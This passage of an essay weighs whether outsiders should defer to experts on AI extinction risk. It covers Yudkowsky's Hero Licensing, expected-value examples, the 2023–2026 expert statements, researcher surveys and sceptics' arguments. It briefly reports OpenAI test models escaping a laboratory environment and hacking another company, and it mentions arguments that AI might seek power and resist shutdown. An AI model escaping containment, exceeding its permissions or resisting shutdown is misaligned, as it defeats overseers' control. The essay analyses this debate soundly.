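*Hero Licensing* also answers a more personal charge, that someone in Yudkowsky's position was not entitled to think he had noticed something a whole field had missed. He wrote most of the dialogue in 2014 and set it in 2010, when his younger self is writing a Harry Potter story and meets a critic called Pat Modesto. A masked stranger, who is plainly the Yudkowsky of 2014, asks how likely the story is to become the most-reviewed of more than 500,000 on its website, or to do at least as well in some other way. The younger Yudkowsky says 10 per cent. Pat says 0.1 per cent at most, and asks what he has written before and which leading authors he has consulted. Yudkowsky calls this demanding to see his "hero license", and thinks Pat is really asking whether he has enough status to try.

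When the conversation turns to AI, Pat thinks contributing to alignment should be easier than writing the most popular story, because hardly anyone else is working on it. A passer-by named Maude Stevens finds this ridiculous, and asks whether a "lone crank" could really have found an important problem that everyone else in his field had ignored. She first says the field already has the problem covered, then that funders must have examined it and found it unimportant, and later that they must be planning to pay for the work when the time is right. She has no evidence for any of this. Yudkowsky thinks people like Maude keep inventing such explanations because they cannot accept that respected institutions might have missed something an unimpressive outsider could see.

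The dialogue is better as a description of a bad habit than as evidence that Yudkowsky was right. He wrote both sides of it, and he knew by then that the story had succeeded. Pat makes a fair point when he says that a lottery winner could also claim to have known in advance. In his review, Alexander doubts that status is the main explanation. If someone who has never taken a maths class announces a proof of a famous conjecture, people who doubt it may just be relying on a rule that is usually right, and sometimes misapplying it, rather than defending the rank of mathematicians.

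### What any crank could say

A campaigner against vaccines could use all four of Yudkowsky's premises. The campaigner could say that doctors are paid to treat patients, not to study the long-term effects of vaccines, that none of them dares to speak first, that anyone can read the evidence online, and that people will die if we wait for the profession to change its mind. If the argument works equally well for someone who is badly wrong, it gives no reason to think that Yudkowsky is right.

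Alexander calls *Inadequate Equilibria* a great book but makes a similar complaint about its attack on modesty. He often tells people that most of the public has a skewed view of politics. They agree but exempt themselves, because they get their facts from a website that cites real studies. Yudkowsky expects his readers to be unusually rational and so able to judge when to trust themselves. Alexander grants that they probably are, but he compares this part of the argument to a book that advises everybody to buy lots of stocks but is marked for delivery only to Warren Buffett. He found only "vague tips" on how to tell when one's own judgement deserves trust.

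Yudkowsky answers elsewhere in the book that no rule of reasoning can stop a determined person from misusing it, and that a crank would ignore advice to be modest anyway. He also argues that fitting the same description as people who are wrong proves little. Dreamers often believe they are awake, but someone who really is awake need not conclude that there's a one in three chance of being asleep. In *Hero Licensing*, he says that a general rule of respecting academics doesn't help much either, because it treats economics, which has relatively high scholarly standards, the same as nutrition science, which has relatively low ones. He says someone who rejects mainstream economics should read an economics textbook.

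Yudkowsky's alternative to modesty is to judge case by case whether a field's incentives produce good answers, and to track how those judgments turn out. He had lost money to a friend who bet that AI would improve on certain measures faster than he expected. Bayesian Investor's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), another review, credits him with clues to where modesty does real harm, but the reviewer remained unconvinced that modesty is generally harmful and thought he undersold the "outside view", which means judging a case by how similar cases turned out. Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, recommends combining the outside view with a detailed look at the case itself.

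### Applying the test to AI in 2017

The incentive test does separate Yudkowsky from the vaccine campaigner. Medical researchers compare thousands of people who received a vaccine with others who did not. A scientist who proved that a common vaccine was dangerous would become famous, and health agencies keep watching for harm after approval. By contrast, in 2017 no researcher's salary depended on correctly forecasting the long-run effects of AI, and nobody could check such a forecast against events until it was too late to matter.

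The same test supports deferring to researchers on other questions about AI. They competed on standard tasks and learned within months whether a method worked, so outsiders had good reason to trust them about what current systems could do. They had much less authority on whether a machine more capable than any person would be safe.

People worried about AI risk do no better by this standard. MIRI depended on donations from individuals, who were unlikely to give if they thought the danger was imaginary, and its staff could not check their predictions about superhuman AI either. By contrast, when the Bank of Japan changed its policy in 2013, outsiders could compare the results with what the critics had said. A reader who applied the test honestly in 2017 would not have trusted either side's authority on the danger and would have had to judge the arguments directly.

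That reader could, however, believe in the risk without defying the whole field, because Russell and Shane Legg were already worried. Believing meant taking a side in an existing dispute between experts, which Yudkowsky considers far easier than making a discovery. Funding and interest had also grown since 2015. This growth counts against Maude's view that funders had good reasons to ignore alignment, although a modest person could reply that AI had improved and the experts had responded to the evidence.

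### Acting on a low credence

Many people who cared about AI risk avoided this argument. They gave the risk a low probability out of respect for the sceptics, but acted anyway because so much was at stake. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, for example, had reasoned this way. Yudkowsky rejects that reasoning. When Pat asks whether his project is so important that a 0.0001 per cent chance of success would be worth it, he replies, "I never say that. Ever."

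Whether a low credence in AI catastrophe was enough to justify action depended on the action. In an example with invented figures, a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, and future generations are ignored. One person gives it a 1 per cent chance and another gives it 20 per cent. They are considering a $100 million research programme that would remove a thousandth of whatever risk there is. If other charities could save a life for $5,000, the programme would have to save more than the 20,000 people that the same money could save elsewhere. The two people are also considering a long pause in AI development, which would remove a tenth of the risk but delay medical advances that would have saved 40 million people.

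| Action | Lives it must save to be worthwhile | Expected lives saved at 1 per cent | Expected lives saved at 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme | 20,000 | 80,000 | 1.6 million |
| Long pause | 40 million | 8 million | 160 million |

Both people should fund the research. The modest person doesn't need to decide whether Yudkowsky is right about the experts, and 1 per cent is too high for this to be Pascal's Mugging. They should disagree about the pause, which makes sense only if the risk is above 5 per cent. A person whose modest credence was 1 per cent would have had to trust their own reading of the arguments, or find better experts to follow, in order to support the pause.

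For many decisions, how much an action would reduce the risk mattered more than one's credence in the risk. The two people's credences differ by a factor of twenty, but guesses about how much good early research could do differed by far more. If the research would remove only a billionth of the risk, it would save fewer than two lives in expectation, even at a credence of 20 per cent.

The low-credence route also relied on somebody having developed the arguments first. Gregory Lewis would say this takes no immodesty, because a researcher can spend years on an idea while expecting it to fail, but much of the early work came from people like Yudkowsky who believed in it. By 2017, a modest reader might in any case have adopted the 5 per cent median from the 2016 AI Impacts survey instead of 1 per cent. If the extremely bad outcome in that survey meant extinction, that reader would have found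 the research clearly worthwhile and the pause exactly break-even.

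## How the 2023 warnings made doubt the position in need of defence

An outsider who believed in AI risk in 2017 had to explain why most prominent AI researchers seemed calm. Yudkowsky blamed their incentives. *Facing AI extinction*, an April 2023 New Scientist article by a researcher with ten years in the field, gave another explanation. The researcher had long known the argument that AI systems might seek power and resist shutdown, but had "figured researchers must have good reasons not to be worried". Karnofsky had made the same assumption in 2007. The researcher now thought the main reasons for their lack of worry were cultural and historical. In this account, after several waves of hype had come to nothing, most researchers stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and they were too quick to dismiss outsiders who did ask.

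By the end of May 2023, some of the most famous people in AI had begun to warn the public about its risks, and people who dismissed those risks had to explain why leading experts were wrong.

### Two statements in the spring of 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* names among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun. Bengio's signature was more informative than Musk's or Russell's, because those two had been warning about AI for years.

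The open letter calling for a pause is weak evidence of what its signatories thought about extinction. It lists propaganda, job losses, machines that might replace humanity and the loss of control over civilisation, and a person could have signed because of any one of these. The heads of the leading laboratories did not sign. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023).

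On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *Statement on AI Risk*, a much shorter text that Altman did sign. Its signatories agree, in a single sentence, that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, as should reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* put the number of signatories at more than 350. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

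The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) mentions several other signatories who would have impressed a modest reader. They included Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and people who wrote the standard textbooks on deep learning and reinforcement learning. The Center had confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. Its staff also noted that no leader of Meta had signed.

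The Center wanted to make it easier for people to voice concern about the worst risks. It also hoped to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts took those risks seriously, so that each worried expert would know about the others and know that everyone else knew too. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2017 that AI would never have a fire alarm. The statement partly served as one, because a researcher could now admit to being worried without looking foolish. It was also the kind of joint statement Matthews had looked for in 2015 and not found.

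### Who had to explain themselves

Before 2023, people who doubted that AI was dangerous could argue that those who understood it best were not worried, and leave believers to explain what these experts had missed. The burden of explanation shifted to the doubters after May 2023, when believers could point out that Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading laboratories were worried. The technical arguments for the danger were mostly the same as before. The journalist Will Douglas Heaven wrote in a 2023 article, summarised by OODA Loop, that a once extreme view had become a mainstream talking point within six months.

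In 2015 Andrew Ng compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and nobody expected him to apologise to his colleagues for it. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter to his readers in June 2023, he wrote that the signatories included scientists he really respected, naming Bengio and Hinton, but that he struggled "to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk for our extinction". He was no more worried than before, but he now presented his doubt as a disagreement with eminent friends.

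Some doubters responded by questioning whether the signatories were sincere, given how much money their companies stood to make. Others pointed to experts who disagreed. VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* describes Hinton and Bengio arguing in public with Ng and LeCun, after years in which all four had been enthusiastic about deep learning. Of the three men who shared the Turing Award for that work, only LeCun had not signed, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. Someone who sided with LeCun was therefore taking a side in a dispute among experts rather than defying all of them, just as believers had done in 2017 by siding with Russell.

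The dispute was more awkward for doubters than it had been for believers, though, because dismissing the serious-risk claim takes more confidence than accepting it. A person can accept the claim by thinking that the chance of catastrophe is at least a few per cent, but to dismiss it they have to be confident that the chance is lower, which is hard for a modest person when well-qualified people disagree. Anyone who accepts the likely-doom claim has the same difficulty, because they have to be confident that the chance is high.

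A doubter could also deny that expert opinion counts for much here. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises judging the argument "on its merits and not the pedigree of its proponent" and suggests that deferring to experts may stop working when uncertainty is high. Yudkowsky made a very similar argument in 2017, when the experts' apparent calm counted against him. The position is reasonable, but anyone who discounts eminent researchers' alarm in 2023 as evidence of danger also has to discount their calm in 2015 as evidence of safety.

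### What a signature is evidence for

The 2023 statement ranks a priority but gives no probability. To sign it honestly, a person had to think that AI might cause extinction, that people could reduce the risk, and that doing so deserved attention on the scale given to pandemics and nuclear war. These beliefs are very close to the serious-risk claim, but they fall short of the likely-doom claim, because a person could hold all three while putting the chance of extinction at 3 per cent. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who signed, had said in 2015 that even a small chance of some scenarios justified time and effort.

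The Center's press release was worded less carefully than the sentence people had signed. Its headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", which sounds like a comparison of how large the risks are. The signatories had compared only how much priority the two risks deserve. A person might give a smaller risk equal priority if hardly anyone was working on it.

An experiment at Harvard shows that agreement with the 2023 sentence reveals little about a person's credence. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk there about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. One item was the 2023 sentence, word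 for word. In another, respondents gave the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

| | Before the event | After the event |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the 2023 sentence | 93% | 96% |
| Put the probability at 40 per cent or more | 57% | 65% |
| Range containing the median probability | 40–60% | 60–80% |

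Before the event, 93 per cent of the audience agreed with the sentence but only 57 per cent put the probability at 40 per cent or more, so at least 36 per cent must have agreed while putting it below 40 per cent. The median answer then moved up one range, while agreement, which had little room to rise, went up three points. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, so their answers are not evidence of what experts or the public believe. But they show that people with very different credences can agree with the same sentence.

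Kestin and Soares also compare their audience with other groups. In a July 2023 poll, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the same sentence, as did about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People therefore don't need expertise to agree with it. A modest person should care about the 2023 list because of who signed it, but the list doesn't show how likely the signatories thought extinction was.

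### From naming a danger to asking for limits

The Future of Life Institute released another statement, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want a ban on building superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can do it "safely and controllably". The statement has gathered more than 71,000 signatures. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again, and the institute also reported signatures from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It did not name Altman, Hassabis or Amodei as signatories.

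The 2025 signatories wanted to write the burden of proof into law. Developers would have to wait for a scientific consensus that superintelligence was safe, whereas in 2015 sceptics had expected people who worried about AI to produce a scientific consensus that it was dangerous. Russell thought this was an ordinary requirement. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes him as saying that it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

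The 2025 list of signatories is harder to use as expert testimony than the 2023 one. It includes Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and several religious leaders, and a modest person has little reason to adopt their views on the technical question. The accompanying text also gives many reasons for concern, from extinction to people losing their economic value. Someone could sign mainly because the public had never consented to superintelligence.

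*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) came from people much closer to the technology, all of them employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced systems. It had 1,134 signatories when it was published on 28 July 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the number later reached 1,171. It said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" AI would then improve too fast for people to understand or control it. Since no company or country wanted to slow down alone, it asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to set the pace deliberately.

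Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. Meta's leaders had been missing from the 2023 list. A disclosure by OpenAI a week earlier probably helped. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that two of OpenAI's test models had escaped from a laboratory environment and hacked another company. But the signatories were asking for the ability to slow AI down, and a person could sign while thinking it was not yet time to use it.

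| Statement | What signatories endorsed | What they could still believe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | That the main dangers are propaganda and lost jobs |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction a global priority | That extinction is unlikely, and that a pause would be a mistake |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | That the strongest objection is the lack of public consent |
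| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | American support for developing ways to control the pace of AI | That nobody needs to slow down yet |

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's number

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He did not think their safety work was fake. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he argued that the researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

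Coxon also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many senior people choose milder words for the press than they use in private. If he is right, the industry is more worried than its public statements suggest. Outsiders cannot check what Coxon heard in private, but one of his senior colleagues soon backed him up in public.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

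Hubinger's reply is better evidence about his beliefs than a signature would be, because it gives a probability, an outcome and a deadline. His figure covers only the death of all humans within the decade. His credence in AI existential risk as a whole should be at least as high, since that also includes later catastrophes and futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. A reader who defers to Hubinger should accept the serious-risk claim, but "more than 10 per cent" is far from "probably", so his number alone does not support the likely-doom claim. His word "personally" suggests that he had not adjusted the figure for other people's views, though he did not say whether he had already taken his colleagues' opinions into account.

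Other people in the industry agreed with Coxon to different degrees. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects several of their posts. Anna Wang of Anthropic called his view a common sentiment among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know what probability he would give to literal extinction, but thought humanity would need to be quite lucky to avoid all the bad outcomes. Hinton told the BBC that 10 per cent was a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, also cites Paul Christiano, who now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control very soon. The replies make it hard to maintain that only outsiders hold this view, but they cannot show how common it is, because people who agree with a famous post are more likely to reply to it than people who are indifferent.

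Senator Bernie Sanders argued that the very people building AI admitted it could threaten humanity's future, and said he would introduce a bill to pause its development and ban superintelligence. He was appealing to the builders' authority, as people had done in 2015 to dismiss the risk. The builders' testimony supports only his claim that AI could pose such a threat. Whether to pause also depends on how large the risk is, what would be lost by pausing and whether a pause would work, and many of the builders disagreed with him on those points.

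### What the company leaders asked for

Amodei is a clear example of someone who takes the risk seriously and opposes stopping. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, the year he signed the statement on extinction. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so he thought studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. By 2026 he thought researchers could learn a great deal from existing models, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He had also become alarmed by how much AI was speeding up its own development, and by the models that had escaped from OpenAI.

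The leaders went further in November. On the 23rd, Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Pachocki had proposed limits for the whole industry. A week later, Amodei outlined legislation that would include speed limits on AI improving itself, and announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him explaining that this was a substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

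On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

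Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's leaders accepted the claim that doom was likely. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A modest person who defers to these leaders would therefore take the danger seriously but expect that careful companies could manage it. Coxon, who knew the same companies from the inside, did not trust them to be careful enough.

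Actions that involve a sacrifice are stronger evidence of sincerity than signatures. A chief executive gave up very little by signing the 2023 statement, which did not oblige the company to do anything. Coxon gave up his career in the industry, and Anthropic gave up at least six weeks. But a sincere person can still be mistaken, so evidence of sincerity is an answer only to doubters who thought the alarm was for show.

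### The people who did not sign

The May 2023 list of signatories, like the list Alexander compiled in 2015, cannot show how common the worry was. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers, almost eight times the number who had signed, and still did not reach the whole field. The employees' 2026 statement has the same weakness, because the number who signed is meaningful only when compared with the number who could have signed.

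A missing signature does not show that someone doubted the risk, either. Some people never saw the statement, some may have shared the worry but disliked the comparison with nuclear war, and some, like LeCun, disagreed. Before 2023, people mistook the silence of AI researchers for a considered rejection of the risk, and treating everyone who did not sign as a sceptic would repeat that mistake.

A believer can reply that modesty does not require experts to be unanimous. If a substantial share of the relevant experts think a catastrophe is possible, a person who averages their opinions will have a credence well above zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one expert in three gives AI catastrophe a 10 per cent chance and the other two give it none. The average is about 3.3 per cent, which is enough to support the claim that the risk is serious, even though most of the experts reject that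 claim.

The reply works only if a substantial share of experts are worried. If one expert in a hundred gives a 10 per cent chance and the rest give none, the average is 0.1 per cent. A list of eminent signatories does not show whether the worried share is substantial or tiny. If such a list were enough, an eminent minority could make any imagined catastrophe a global priority by signing a letter about it.

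Because of the signatures, anyone who is confident that the risk is negligible now has to explain what Hinton, Bengio and the others have got wrong. But to arrive at a credence, a modest person also needs answers from researchers who did not select themselves by signing. Kestin and Soares cite the 2023 survey, in which 1,321 researchers answered a question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent.

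## The sceptics' case that experts do not agree on extinction

A median estimate of 5 per cent is enough for a modest person to accept the serious-risk claim. Modest sceptics agree that outsiders should follow AI researchers, but argue that the estimate misrepresents them and that most worry about ordinary harms such as misinformation and lost jobs. Immodest sceptics trust their own technical judgement over that of their worried colleagues. The best known is Yann LeCun, who said in October 2026 that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). A better survey could change a modest sceptic's mind, but probably not LeCun's, since he already knows that eminent colleagues disagree with him.

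### What worries AI researchers most

The modest sceptics' best evidence is a large survey from University College London. In June and July 2024, the team asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports 3,718 answers, which the team sorted by hand into about fifty categories, placing each answer in up to three.

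| Greatest worry about AI | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Harm to the environment | 1.3% |

The respondents were also optimistic about AI overall. About 87 per cent thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9 per cent thought the risks were greater, compared with 28 per cent in an official British survey of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as an ordinary technology and worry about how people will use it. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, agrees in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that extinction is a small part of their concerns. But she concedes that the 3 per cent "doesn't tell the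 full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI.

Even with that group added, only between 4 and 7.4 per cent of respondents named existential risk, alignment or both. The figure is a range because one answer could go into both categories. Some of the alignment worries were also about ordinary harms. One respondent, for example, feared that people would use AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it was aligned with their interests.

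The more serious difficulty is that asking researchers for their greatest worry does not measure how likely they think extinction is. Only 1.3 per cent of the AI researchers named harm to the environment, but that does not mean the other 98.7 per cent think AI does the environment no harm. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance, and thinks misinformation is certain, could easily name misinformation. The 3 per cent figure from University College London is therefore compatible with a 5 per cent median in the AI Impacts survey.

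Some respondents rejected the risk outright. One who feared malicious use added, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself". But the team did not ask the others how likely they thought extinction was, so nobody can tell how many agreed. The answers do not show a consensus about any ordinary harm either, because even malicious use came up in barely one answer in ten.

The 87 per cent figure has a similar limitation. It combines people who think the benefits are greater than the risks with people who think they are about equal, and someone can expect great benefits and still see a serious risk. In another survey that O'Donovan and colleagues describe, Luye Bao and colleagues found that 40.9 per cent of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits.

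The team deliberately left out probabilities. It criticises the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and Karanam writes that the value of her respondents' views did not lie in their "predictive power". This is a reasonable position, but it weakens the modest sceptics' case. If AI researchers cannot forecast extinction, a modest person loses a reason to believe 5 per cent without gaining one to believe something lower.

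### Who answered, and when

O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had recently written papers on AI. Their reported response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the survey. They kept 4,260 responses for analysis, about 4.3 per cent of those invited, and 3,718 people, about 3.7 per cent, answered the question about the greatest worry. The team expects that respondents differ somewhat from those who did not respond, but nobody knows whether this made worry about existential risk look more or less common than it is.

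The paper came out in March 2026, but the answers were then nearly two years old. The respondents had not seen the advances of 2025 and 2026, or the test models that escaped from OpenAI in July 2026. Their views on how far AI would advance probably affected their worries. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable, though they were given no definition of it and were not asked when it would arrive. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5 per cent worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not. If later progress has persuaded some of the others that it is inevitable, the share who worry about extinction may have risen.

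Many researchers may also have thought little about the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, reports that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Still, some sceptics have considered the subject and want less discussion of it. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that people were using vague talk of extinction as "a smokescreen" to distract from more urgent problems. He may be right that such talk draws attention away from other problems, but it could do so even if the danger is real.

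### Probabilities without a method

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone has an estimate worth following. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none of them works for extinction by AI.

One way to estimate the risk of extinction from AI is to count similar past events. Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and their estimate might vary by 20 per cent depending on which drivers they choose. People who try this for AI have compared it to the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that neither comparison can show how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

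Another way is to calculate the probability from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike although no human has ever seen one. They use observations of thousands of small impacts to work out how often large ones should happen, and they use physics to estimate roughly how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a catastrophe. There is no comparable theory for AI, because the danger depends on future inventions and on how governments and companies behave.

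Sceptics argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI rest on personal judgement, which people normally trust only if the forecaster has a good record. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100. The median superforecaster, someone selected for unusually accurate past forecasts, gave 0.38 per cent. The two groups spent months trying to persuade each other, but few people changed their minds.

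Narayanan and Kapoor use two imaginary forecasters to explain why a good forecasting record would be weak evidence that someone can estimate very small risks. Both know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. When the true chance is one in a million, that forecaster exaggerates it by a factor of ten thousand. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, however, only one event in a hundred has a chance below 1 per cent, and even then the exaggeration barely worsens the forecaster's score. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

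The example is convincing, but it doesn't show that estimates of AI risk are too high. A forecaster's record could not confirm an estimate of one in a million either. Narayanan and Kapoor give separate reasons to suspect exaggeration. People often become AI researchers because they already believe that AI will change the world, and forecasters often belong to communities that worry about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they find these less persuasive. They set them aside because they think that anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom should carry the burden of proof. This principle concerns what governments may do, so someone could accept it while privately putting the risk at 10 per cent.

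They also point out that people interpret the same figure very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. Someone like Khan could have told University College London that AI's benefits outweighed its risks.

The argument reached a wider audience after September 2026, when Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction at more than 10 per cent. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) called such figures "a hunch with a percent sign". That is fair, and Hubinger had called the estimate personal. But if his estimate lacks a sound method, so does LeCun's near-certainty that extinction will not happen.

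### Deciding without a reliable number

Governments have to decide whether to restrict AI even if nobody can give them a reliable probability. With the invented figures used earlier, a long pause in AI development was worthwhile only if the risk was above 5 per cent. A government that rejected such a pause would be acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if none of its officials had estimated it.

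Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would be useful even if the risk were negligible. This approach works well for cheap measures. The $100 million research programme in the same example was worthwhile at both 1 per cent and 20 per cent, so a government could fund it without settling the argument. The approach works less well for drastic measures such as the pause, which are a mistake if the risk is small and may be essential if it is large.

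A reader who commented on the essay objected that uncertainty "cuts both ways", and asked why policies should not also have to help if the risk is high. The reader also pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and "likely to increase" existential risk. That is itself a judgement about the probability of extinction, and it is hard to see how they can know which policies would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it.

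Another commenter made a point that supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The chance of an asteroid strike if people do nothing has a clear meaning, but there is no AI risk unless people build AI, and companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a good product. An estimate of "10 per cent" alone leaves unclear how much of that effort the forecaster assumes. Greg Kestin and Nate Soares partly addressed this at Harvard by asking what would happen if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, but respondents still had to guess how careful the companies would be.

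### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor gave their own view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species that might become superintelligent and act on its own. O'Donovan and colleagues borrow the phrase "normal technology" to describe what their respondents believed.

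Whether this view rules out a catastrophe depends on how quickly AI can change the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that people and organisations adapt slowly, and that this will hold back the effects of AI even if its abilities grow fast. A hospital, for example, can't reorganise itself within a week of a better model's release. They therefore want society to become more resilient, and they regard alignment as only one of several defences. The argument is strong for technologies that spread only when people choose to adopt them, but weaker for an AI system that acts without permission, because such a system would not have to wait for organisations to adapt.

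In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that the normal-technology view was correct "unless and until" something broke the pattern, such as AI systems improving themselves. He thought people should take that possibility seriously. He, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani have since founded a research organisation that will study self-improvement, among other subjects. Narayanan's position is much more cautious than LeCun's. It gives readers reason to doubt that doom is likely, but also to watch closely what happens when companies automate AI research.

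### Who profits from talk of extinction

Many sceptics think companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. LeCun gave the simplest version in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), telling people not to listen to chief executives because they have "a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful. Warning that a product might end the world does make it sound powerful. But five months later he told Forlini that the same executives' talk of AI killing everyone was bad for the industry and "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If the warnings drive customers away, it is difficult to explain them as a way to increase sales, although the executives might be bad at marketing.

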